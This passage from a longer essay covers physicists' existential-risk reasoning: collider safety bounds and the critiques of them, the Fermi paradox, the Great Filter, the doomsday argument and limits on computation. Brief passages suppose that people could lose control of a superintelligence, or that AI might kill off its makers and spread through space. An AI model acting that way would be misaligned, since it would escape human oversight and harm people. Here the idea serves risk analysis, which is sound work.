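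To close the gap, they considered the rarer cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the galaxy's gas until it collapsed into stars. A strangelet inside a star would then consume it, releasing at least about as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this they calculated that the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, and concluded that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years.

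Jaffe and colleagues wrote that others had pointed out a loophole even in this bound, since a strangelet might last long enough to do damage at Brookhaven but decay in space long before it reached a star. The committee thought such possibilities far-fetched and based its case on theory, with the evidence from the Moon and stars as extra support.

### 120 expected deaths

Kent objected to the claim that the astronomical bounds were reassuring by themselves. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he accepted that most physicists found the theoretical arguments convincing. Over the ten years Brookhaven planned to run the machine, the main bound on the risk from Dar and his co-authors comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so the bound allowed for as many as 120 deaths in expectation. Kent argued that no government would have approved the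 collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk equal to the bound should be at least as unacceptable.

He also corrected the claim about 500 million years. A yearly risk of 2 in a billion adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. The bound therefore allowed a high probability that the machine would destroy the Earth at some point in the period for which Dar and his colleagues had called it safe.

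The Brookhaven committee had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their review, they wrote that one of their more cautious bounds, about 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". That bound, multiplied by the world's population, allows 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, they withdrew the remark, refined their calculations and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent noted how much their position had changed. He was more troubled that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never went back to the government or the press with the revised case.

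Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the number of people on Earth. He had a point, because the product is a ceiling on expected deaths, not a forecast, but Kent had said so himself. Kent's test for any bound was whether we would go ahead if the risk really were that high. If we wouldn't, the bound is not enough, and we need another argument to show that the experiment is safe. So the physicists could argue that theory ruled out the disaster, but they could not claim that the bound was enough without it.

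Kent then asked how small a bound would have to be. British rules on radioactive waste did not tolerate a risk above about one in a million a year of killing a handful of people. If a disaster that kills a billion times as many people should be a billion times less likely, the limit for killing everybody is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers it to about 10⁻²². Kent admitted that such strict limits might hold up worthwhile research, and that the benefits of an experiment can justify some risk. His second limit also depends on giving future lives full weight, unlike the calculation of 120 expected deaths. Applied to Compton's three in a million, that calculation gives about 7,000 expected deaths for the world population of 1945.

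### Why survival proves so little

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explained why the Earth's survival since RHIC started up in 2000 is weaker evidence against such fears than it seems. Hut and Rees had relied on similar evidence, that the universe had survived its cosmic rays. *Nature* published a shorter version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper.

Their objection concerns an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only survivors are there to observe it. Suppose vacuum decay typically sterilises a region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be sterilised early, but a few would last billions of years by luck. Anybody able to ask about the danger would live on one of those few and would look back on a long, quiet history, as we do. So we cannot conclude from our own long history that catastrophes are rare.

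One way to avoid the bias is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system have survived. If one had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, astronomers would still detect its gravity but would no longer see an ordinary planet. Planets around other stars have also survived, as have many stars more than 10 billion years old. This is evidence against the strangelet and black hole disasters, provided that the destruction of one body would not also have destroyed us.

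The survival of other planets and stars can't be used to rule out frequent vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and would destroy us before we could see it destroy anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed much earlier. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted long enough to produce a planet as late as ours, and most observers would find themselves on older ones.

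If catastrophes strike at random, with an average wait of τ years, the chance that a region survives for t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is one billion years, for example, a region is about 22 times more likely to survive for 6 billion years than for 9.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by this chance of survival. The result showed which formation dates observers should expect their planets to have, for any value of τ. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because on their assumptions a longer evolution reduces the number of observers on early and late planets by the same factor.

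If the average wait for such a catastrophe were short, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves on a planet as young as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom could therefore rule out an average wait of less than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years at 99.9%, which means at most about one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that the relevant collisions happen in nature at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. That comes to fewer than 0.006 expected deaths a year, far below the 120 in ten years that had bothered Kent.

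In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the date of the Earth's formation gives no information about the risk of a disaster that can only strike a planet that already exists. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so frequent asteroids would not favour planets that formed early. He was right about asteroids and most of the other dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. Vacuum decay is different because it would wreck a region of space whether or not the region contained a planet. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and base their numerical limit on vacuum decay alone.

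Kent's complaint about accelerators is harder to answer. The factor of a thousand depends on assumptions that the Brookhaven committee found reasonable, but under the committee's most cautious assumptions the factor is only ten. The bound then rises to 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or about 0.6 expected deaths a year. Kent also thought it contentious to call even 10⁻¹² "reassuringly small", since it is a thousand times the limit he had derived from the radiation rules.

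Tegmark and Bostrom noted that their bounds apply only to catastrophes that strike regardless of what people do and that sterilise a planet permanently. The bounds do not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or any other danger that becomes possible only when somebody invents the technology for it. "In other words, we still have plenty to worry about", they wrote. Their references include Rees's 2003 book and Bostrom's 2002 paper.

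### When the argument may be wrong

By the time CERN was preparing its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), some estimates of the risk had become so low that they were hard to take seriously, because it is very hard to be that sure of anything, including one's own calculations. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, spoke at an Oxford conference of a black-hole disaster with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

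Three researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford turned this suspicion into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report only gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument holds, and the second covers the case where it contains a serious mistake. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the second term is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

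Ord and colleagues found errors easily. The designers of the hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. The calculation by Dar and his co-authors took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk they had calculated. The Brookhaven machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction to its safety case.

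The formula is right, but its inputs are hard to choose. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the danger real. If Dar's team had made an error in step 17, there would still be no reason to think that negative strangelets exist, so P(X | not A) might be far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and his colleagues admitted that nobody knows this probability. They replied that anyone relying on a very low value should argue for it, which seems fair when the possible loss is the whole Earth. They also considered the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. It wouldn't, because with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world.

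Adding an independent argument improves a safety case more than making an existing calculation more precise. In their safety analysis for the LHC, Mangano and Steven Giddings started from Stephen Hawking's prediction that any black holes it produced should evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed this evaporation, so they also considered the possibility that Hawking was wrong. They showed that stable black holes of the dangerous kind would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster could therefore happen only if several arguments failed together. Ord and his colleagues praised this approach, though they still wanted more work done before the collider started.

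### What carries over to AI

Rees, Wilczek and Tegmark each contributed to these calculations before they warned about AI, which is good evidence that practice with accident risks helped to prepare them. They had already treated the end of the world as a subject for journal papers. But Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz did the same kind of work, and none of them helped to found CSER or FLI. The results also don't explain the alarm about AI, since nearly all of them showed little or no danger. A physicist could just as easily have learned from them that people who warn of doomsday haven't done the calculations.

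Unlike the accelerators, AI has no natural experiment that bounds its risk. Cosmic rays had been causing collisions like those at RHIC for billions of years, but nobody knows of any place where superintelligences have been built many times without harm. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of dangers included hostile robots that colonise space, but only ones arriving from elsewhere. A limit on how often alien machines destroy planets does not bound the risk from machines that people build.

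The formula from Ord and his colleagues applies to AI mainly when somebody claims that the danger is negligible. If a company's safety case put the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the case would matter much more than that number. A small allowance for error hardly changes an estimate that is already 10%. The practical advice from Ord and his colleagues is easier to apply to AI. They suggested having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second team tries to show that the project is dangerous. They also suggested checking a theory of big disasters against smaller, more common ones. Today's AI systems fail often enough to allow some of that checking, though it's unclear how much we can learn about a superintelligence from their failures. Kent wanted people to agree on the acceptable risk in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.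 Both proposals suit AI companies at least as well as physicists.

We still have to make a decision without a bound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that AI is not a case of a minute probability multiplied by a gigantic loss, since the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. The published figures are indeed that large, but they may be wrong.

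Tegmark has tried to revive the tradition under Compton's name. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he wanted AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence, and that he put the chance of an existential threat from highly advanced AI at 90%. That 90% is a judgement, even if calculation went into it. The physicists got their bounds from what astronomers would have seen if the risk had been higher, such as missing planets or extra supernovae. No observation so far rules out a Compton constant of 5% or of 99%, so any estimate depends on assumptions about future machines and the people overseeing them. If companies published their figures and assumptions, outsiders could at least challenge the assumptions, as Kent did with Brookhaven's.

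## Does the study of the universe give reasons to fear human extinction?

The accelerator calculations used the survival of planets and stars to put an upper limit on one kind of risk. Three broader arguments also draw conclusions about humanity's prospects from facts about the universe: how long the stars will burn, the absence of any sign of aliens, and our place in the sequence of all the people who will ever live. How much we should fear extinction depends on how likely it is and how much it would destroy, and an argument can be right about how much it would destroy without helping us estimate how likely it is.

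### How much there is to lose

How long a star burns depends mainly on its mass. Adams and Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe* (1997), use the rough rule that a star with M times the mass of the Sun lasts

10¹⁰ × M^(−α) years,

where α is between 3 and 4 for small stars. The Sun itself gets about 10 billion years and has used nearly half of them. A star a tenth as heavy gets 10 trillion or more, because it burns its fuel so slowly and because currents inside it keep carrying fresh hydrogen to the centre. Most stars are small. About 80% of all the stars that have ever formed have hardly begun to age, and the galaxy will go on making new ones until it runs short of gas, in a trillion years or more.

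The physicist Freeman Dyson had opened the subject in 1979 with *Time Without End*, a paper that Adams and Laughlin call seminal. Dyson argued that in a universe that expands forever, intelligent beings could make a finite store of energy last indefinitely by thinking ever more slowly and hibernating for ever longer periods. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, which probably defeats his scheme. But the point about extinction doesn't depend on an infinite future, because even a trillion years is five million times as long as our species has existed.

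The argument from the long future has four premises: the universe can support life for a very long time; if humanity survives its present dangers, our descendants have a fair chance of using much of that time; their lives would be worth living; and their lives matter as much as ours, even though they don't exist yet. If all four are true, extinction now would prevent almost everything of value that could ever have come from the Earth.

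In a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* essay on nuclear winter, Carl Sagan estimated how many people could yet live on Earth alone if humanity avoided extinction. He assumed that the population stayed at nearly five billion, its level at the time, that people lived about 100 years, and that humanity lasted ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes, or about 500 trillion people. By this count, extinction would be about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

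In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) extended the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's figure for simulated minds is much larger, at about 10²⁹ lives a second. He assumed that a civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from one star, and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

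Bostrom concluded from these numbers that someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. A delay therefore wastes only a tiny share of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk reduces the expected total by as much as a delay of ten million years.

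Physics supports only the first premise and part of the second. Many people reject the fourth because they think we owe something to people who exist or will exist, but nothing to people who might never be born. On that view, nobody is wronged if the 500 trillion never live. Bostrom replied that extinction would still take about 40 years of life from each person now alive. He conceded that this would make preventing it a very important cause, in the same range as fighting poverty and disease, but not an overriding one. He added that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy if medicine could stop ageing, and that it would be rash to put the chance below 1%. That possibility makes the stakes enormous again for existing people, but it weakens the case for caution, since they need the technology before they die.

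Another objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of their actions over millions of years. Scientists have struggled to do so even over ten. Szilard drafted the 1939 letter to Roosevelt to guard against a German atomic bomb. Germany never built one, but the letter helped lead the United States to do so. The usual reply is that extinction is an exception because it is predictably permanent. That supports the claim that extinction would last, but it doesn't establish that any particular campaign or research programme makes extinction less likely, or that the future it would preserve is a good one.

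The case also depends on whether other civilisations exist. Bostrom noted in passing that the larger the region one counts, the less sure one can be that no other civilisation will have settled part of it before we arrive. If intelligent life is common, our extinction would be a disaster for us, but others might fill the galaxy in our place, whereas nobody will replace us if we are alone.

### The silent sky

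In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has billions of stars older than the Sun, and its disc is about 10 billion years old. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a civilisation able to travel between stars would need 1 to 100 million years to cross the galaxy. At least one should therefore have reached Earth by now, but apparently none has.

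The economist Robin Hanson turned this puzzle into a warning in *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), an essay first posted in 1996. It lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the stars: a suitable star system, a molecule that can copy itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, animals with many cells, tool users with big brains, our present stage, and the spread through space. No star that we can see has produced a civilisation that completed all nine steps and left visible changes. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called whatever stops nearly everything along this path the Great Filter.

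Our prospects depend on where the filter lies. If the hard step was an early one, such as the first self-copying molecule, we were lucky to get past it and may have a long future. If all the early steps were easy, something nearly always stops civilisations at about our level, and it will probably stop us. This is why Hanson thought a signal from aliens would be bad news. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently of life on Earth would also be bad news, because it would suggest that the first steps are easy.

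Life appeared early on Earth, but this is only weak evidence that the first step was easy. Hanson, building on work by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, explained why with an example. Suppose you have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail. In the rare cases where you succeed, the last three locks take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The 100-hour lock takes no longer on average than the 10-hour one because you succeed only if all the locks open within the hour. Likewise, any planet where somebody is studying fossils is one of the rare successes, so how long a step took there is a poor guide to how hard it was. This is another observation selection effect, like the one that undermined the evidence from Earth's survival.

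Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps behind us. He was unimpressed by astronomers who supposed that advanced civilisations destroy themselves or grow too wise to expand. That would explain the silence only if nearly all of them did so. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* offers an explanation of the kind he doubted, arguing that no civilisation can keep growing exponentially. That would be a far milder fate than extinction, because a civilisation can stop growing and survive.

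Tegmark instead took the same silence to mean that we are probably the only civilisation in the observable universe. In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), he assumed we know almost nothing about how far apart independently evolved civilisations typically are, so he treated every power of ten, in metres, as equally likely. The lack of visitors suggests that the distance is greater than the radius of our galaxy, about 10²¹ metres, and the edge of the observable universe is about 10²⁷ metres away. Only six powers of ten would therefore put our nearest neighbours somewhere we could in principle see, while there is no limit to the number of powers of ten beyond that.

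That conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption, which spreads belief over distances without limit. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reaches a more moderate version of it by a better route. The paper uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations we could detect in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, among them the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and the average time for which a civilisation remains detectable. People usually put in one best guess for each factor, and the paper shows with a toy example how this misleads. Suppose nine unknown probabilities each lie between 0 and 0.2. If you set each at 0.1, the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none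 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If you instead let each probability vary over its whole range, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time, because a few low values among the nine are enough to make the product tiny.

For the real equation, they judged that science leaves the rate at which life begins uncertain by some 200 powers of ten. Without counting the silence as evidence, they calculated a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Counting it raised these chances to between 53% and 99.6%, and between 39% and 85%, depending on how strong the evidence is taken to be. Failed searches for radio signals hardly change the figures, but the absence of any alien settlement changes them a lot.

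If there was a good chance all along that the sky would be empty, we don't need a universal catastrophe to explain it. When Sandberg and colleagues revised their estimates to account for the silence, their central estimate for the fraction of planets where life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their estimate of how long civilisations last fell by a factor of about two at most. The silent sky is therefore very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. This result depends on their judgment about how little biologists know. It would change if someone narrowed the uncertainty about our evolutionary past to less than about seven powers of ten, because the filter would then be less likely to lie in our past.

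Another difficulty with using the Great Filter as a warning about AI is that a superintelligence that replaced its makers would still be there. A nuclear war or a plague might leave a planet quiet, but a superintelligence could want the energy of other stars at least as much as its makers did. Hanson expected machine intelligences to be among the likeliest colonists, since a small probe can carry one and it needs no air or food. If AI had often killed off its makers elsewhere, we might expect to see the machines. The silence would fit machines that destroyed their makers and then stopped, or that had no use for other stars, but almost all of them would have to be like that.

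Tegmark's reading is therefore in tension with the Great Filter warning. If life is extremely rare, the hard steps are probably behind us, and the absence of visible alien life is not a sign that we will go extinct. But our extinction would be a greater loss, because there would be no one else to carry on.

### The doomsday argument

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, who later became an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. Nothing about the timing of his visit was special, so he assumed that he had arrived at a random moment in the Wall's existence, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. In Gott's account, which Caves repeats in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he told a friend that the Wall, then eight years old, had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

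In 1993 Gott published the rule in *Nature* with 95% confidence in place of 50%. If you see something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95%. The future is then between one thirty-ninth and 39 times as long as the past, because at least one fortieth of the lifetime has passed and at least one fortieth remains. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so dividing and multiplying by 39 gives a future of between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

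Newspapers reported this as a sign of approaching doom. Science Musings' *Astrophysicist’s apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993), a column from the following month, quotes an Associated Press headline that began with "Repent". But the range is not frightening for anyone now alive. Under Gott's rule, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y years. For humanity, with a past of 200,000 years, the chance of extinction over the next century is 100 in 200,100, or about 1 in 2,000.

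That small number depends on treating our position in time as random. The population has grown so much that a person picked at random from history is more likely to have lived recently, so many writers on the subject count births instead of years. They commonly assume that 60 billion people have been born so far, which gives a 95% range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 13 billion in a century. The chance that humanity ends before that many more births is 13 in 73, or about 18%, compared with 1 in 2,000 when the same rule is applied to years.

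Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defended the rule by citing its record. On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, he noted how long 44 plays and musicals in New York had been running. Forty had closed by the time he reported the results, all within the limits he had predicted. Of 313 heads of state and government in office that day, the rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one still undecided. He also named cases where the rule doesn't apply. For example, a wedding guest shouldn't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come specifically to see it begin.

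These tests show that the rule works on average for a group of things at all stages of their lives. Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, objected that they do not justify a prediction about a single thing whose age is known. He collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to members of his department. Under Gott's rule, a dog of any age has an even chance of living as long again, so a 14-year-old dog has a 50% chance of reaching 28, which is clearly too high. Gott replied that the formula must be applied to all the dogs or to a random dog, not to a group chosen for being old. But humanity is a single case, and we know its age. Caves (2008) later argued in *Predicting future duration from present age* that both of the usual derivations of the rule fail.

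Caves also complained that the rule ignores everything else we might find out. Gott partly agreed. He got a tighter forecast for Bill Clinton's time in office from the records of earlier presidents and the limits in the Constitution. He argued that we have no such records for other intelligent species, so his formula may be the best available. But we know more about humanity than its age. For nearly all of those 200,000 years nobody had nuclear weapons or could alter a virus, and a rule that uses only the total age cannot take account of a danger that is 80 years old.

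The argument that Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed allows for such knowledge. In one version of Leslie's illustration, one urn has balls numbered 1 to 10 and another has balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn without knowing which it is and draw ball number 7. The chance of this was 1 in 10 with the small urn and 1 in 1,000 with the large one, so you are 100 times as likely to have the small urn as the large one.

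Now replace the balls with people. Suppose that either humanity dies out soon, after 200 billion births in all, or it spreads through space and reaches 200 trillion. Having weighed the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on, you give early doom a probability of 5%. Then you notice that you are roughly the 60 billionth person. If you could equally well have been any human, the chance of having exactly this number is 1,000 times greater if the total is small. You therefore multiply the odds by 1,000:

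(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98.

The probability of early doom has risen from 5% to 98%. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* starts from the same 5% and concludes that the probability is "very close to one". The size of the increase depends on how many more people would live in a long future than if doom came early. If there would be only ten times as many, the probability rises from 5% to about 34%.

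The conclusion is less fatalistic than it looks, because it still depends on the ordinary risk. Reducing that risk from 5% to 0.01% would lower the final figure from 98% to about 9%. But people cannot learn from the argument which risk to work on.

It is hard to say what is wrong with the doomsday argument, even though it can easily feel like a trick. One objection is that an early human could have used the same reasoning and would have been wrong. Defenders answer that any method that works 95% of the time fails the other 5%, and that if everyone who ever lived used the argument, most would be right. Bostrom (2008), in *The doomsday argument*, reported that philosophers had examined it closely without finding a simple flaw.

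The argument faces two serious objections. The first concerns the reference class, the group from which you are supposed to be a random draw. It might include only *Homo sapiens*, or also earlier hominins, or also any machines that can wonder about their place in history, and the argument gives no basis for choosing. If the class leaves out our much-altered descendants, then even if the argument is sound, "doom" may mean only that people like us have turned into something else. The second objection is that nobody has independent data on how long civilisations last. Tegmark and Bostrom also treated us as random observers when they used the Earth's formation date to put an upper limit on the risk of vacuum decay, but they had an independent estimate of when habitable planets formed.

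The other objection, the self-indication reply, holds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. With 200 trillion people, there are 1,000 times as many chances for you to be one of them, so on this view you should multiply the odds of the long future by 1,000 before looking at your birth number. Looking at the number then divides the odds by 1,000, which brings you back to 5%. Caves made a similar point against Gott with a traveller who boards tram number 100 and tries to guess how many trams the town has. If the town is his home, it is probably big, since most people live in big towns. Gott accepted that the two effects cancel if you know how town sizes vary, but denied that they do if you start from complete ignorance.

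Philosophers illustrate a problem with the self-indication reply by imagining that physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. If a person's existence is evidence for a larger population, a philosopher could declare the theory with more observers almost certain and tell the physicists that they don't need an experiment to decide. Few people can accept that, or that a birth number can raise a probability from 5% to 98%. Since both sides have implications that seem absurd, it would be unwise to raise one's estimate of extinction much because of the doomsday argument. Hanson didn't want to ignore the argument, but he thought its force depends far more on extra assumptions than the case for a Great Filter does.

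### What the long view did to Rees and Tegmark

In 1969, long before he wrote about the end of civilisation, Rees published a paper on what would happen if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed. Adams and Laughlin cite it as one of the few early efforts to study the end of the universe. In lectures, Rees has often remarked that most educated people know about the billions of years of evolution behind us but think of humans as the final product, whereas astronomers know that the Sun is less than halfway through its life. He likes to add that whatever watches the Sun die will be as different from us as we are from bacteria.

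In *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. He meant the risk of collapse or grave setback, not specifically extinction. Although he discussed the doomsday argument, he based his fear mostly on what small groups could soon do with biotechnology and other new tools. The long future explains why he thought a bad century would matter so much, but he could not have derived the 50% from it, because that figure was a judgment about people and laboratories.

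Rees bet on part of that judgment. He wagered that bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. By the end of that year, Covid-19 had killed well over a million people. Whether Rees was right depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and scientists still disagree about that. Even if it did, the pandemic did not come close to ending civilisation, so the bet is at most a small test of his larger forecast.

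Tegmark publicly linked cosmology and human survival before he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2013, as a cosmologist at MIT, he gave a talk for Bostrom's institute in Oxford called "The future of life: a cosmic perspective". The talk covered the cosmic background radiation, the ultimate fate of the universe, and then what people must do to survive. He and his colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute nine months after a notice of the talk appeared online.

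He was more explicit in the 2022 interview that Wiblin and Harris published. Through a telescope, he said, the universe still looks mostly dead, with life as "just a tiny perturbation". He thought that technology now within reach could let life spread and make much of the universe come alive, or might instead drive us extinct. He described this as both an exciting opportunity and a moral responsibility. He based this on the argument from the long future and his belief that we are probably alone, and did not present the apparent lack of life elsewhere as a reason to expect disaster.

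Tegmark's account of his motives may be tidier than the one he would have given at the time, as people's later accounts usually are. He also told his interviewer that he tends to be obsessed with the big picture, and that as a teenager he had picked out the two biggest questions he could think of, the universe outside us and the one in our heads. Perhaps the same temperament drew him to both cosmology and humanity's future, rather than one leading him to the other. That would help explain why cosmologists are so prominent among the campaigners, even if studying the universe does not itself lead people to take up the cause.

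Most people who study the universe plainly don't take up human extinction as a cause. Adams and Laughlin calculated the future out to 10¹⁰⁰ years in a paper that grew out of a university course on death, extinction and the future of humanity, but they left the question of life aside. Those who drew practical conclusions reached different ones. Gott worried that we would lose the ability to leave the Earth before we had used it. Human spaceflight was only 32 years old in 1993, so his rule predicted that it would last between 10 months and 1,248 more years, and he urged people to establish a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years. Hanson suggested more care with ecosystems, caution about physics experiments that might destroy the world, and sealed habitats in which a few people could outlast a catastrophe. Studying the universe can persuade someone that human survival matters more than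 almost anything else, but people had other reasons for putting AI at the top of their list of concerns.

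## Why did they put artificial intelligence ahead of other dangers?

Like others who worried about AI, the physicists feared that AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion and a loss of control. They also argued that intelligence is a kind of information processing, and that the laws of physics allow far more of it than brains do. For these reasons, Tegmark and Aguirre came to rank AI ahead of nuclear war and engineered diseases. Rees and Wilczek accepted most of this argument, but they expected AGI to arrive later and worried more about nearer dangers.

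### Intelligence without flesh and blood

*Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017) argues that intelligence does not require flesh, blood or carbon atoms, and uses sound as an analogy. A physicist can calculate how a sound fades with distance, bends through an open door and echoes off a wall without knowing what air is made of. The only property of the air in the wave equation is the speed of the wave. Computation does not depend on a particular material either. Alan Turing proved that very different machines can perform the same computations. Engineers could therefore keep replacing the parts inside computers without changing the software, and by Tegmark's estimate they have made computing about 10¹⁸ times cheaper since his grandmothers were born.

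That conclusion also depends on thinking being computation, which Turing's proof doesn't establish. Physicists usually argue for this premise from the fact that brains are ordinary matter. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk for Edge, Wilczek (2019) pointed out that experimenters have tested the known laws of physics in conditions far more extreme than those inside a brain. He thought engineers could therefore in principle reproduce everything that goes on in one. But AI researchers had come to believe this independently of cosmologists. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, quotes a passage from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that calls this view the conventional wisdom in AI research.

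Tegmark also thinks that consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't rely on this, because a machine could outwit people without feeling anything.

A more practical difficulty is that evolution never separated hardware from software. The physicist Sean Carroll made this point for Edge in 2015, noting that neurons, and the bodies around them, serve as both. Substrate independence makes thinking machines possible, but it does not make them easy to build, because nobody has a copy of the brain's program to run on a computer.

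### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum price for forgetting. A bit is a single 0 or 1. When a computer erases one, the information has to go somewhere, and unless it moves to another bit it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat that this can produce is

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, reported measurements on tiny magnets that agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), some physicists still dispute the principle, though most accept it, and today's computers use about a billion times more energy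 than the minimum.

A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics*. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Joseph Carlsmith used this kind of calculation for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to put a ceiling on the computing power needed to match a brain, but his best guess was far lower. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. That is a hundredth of the figure Bostrom had used in 2003. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts at Landauer's limit would support the equivalent of about 7,000 brains.

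Biologists disagree about how close brains come to the minimum energy use. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements on blowflies, whose eyes and nerves spend about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each bit of visual information, about 17 million times the minimum. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* uses a different model, which counts each new stretch of a nerve signal as erasing the one before, and concludes that the human brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum, though it calls its estimate of that minimum a rough reference. If that figure is right, machines that erase bits can't do much more per watt than brains. They could still do more in total, because they can be larger and use more power.

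Landauer's limit also applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer can in principle flip a bit without producing any heat, because the flip can be reversed. He adds that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do every computation with reversible steps. Nobody knows how to do this quickly on a large scale.

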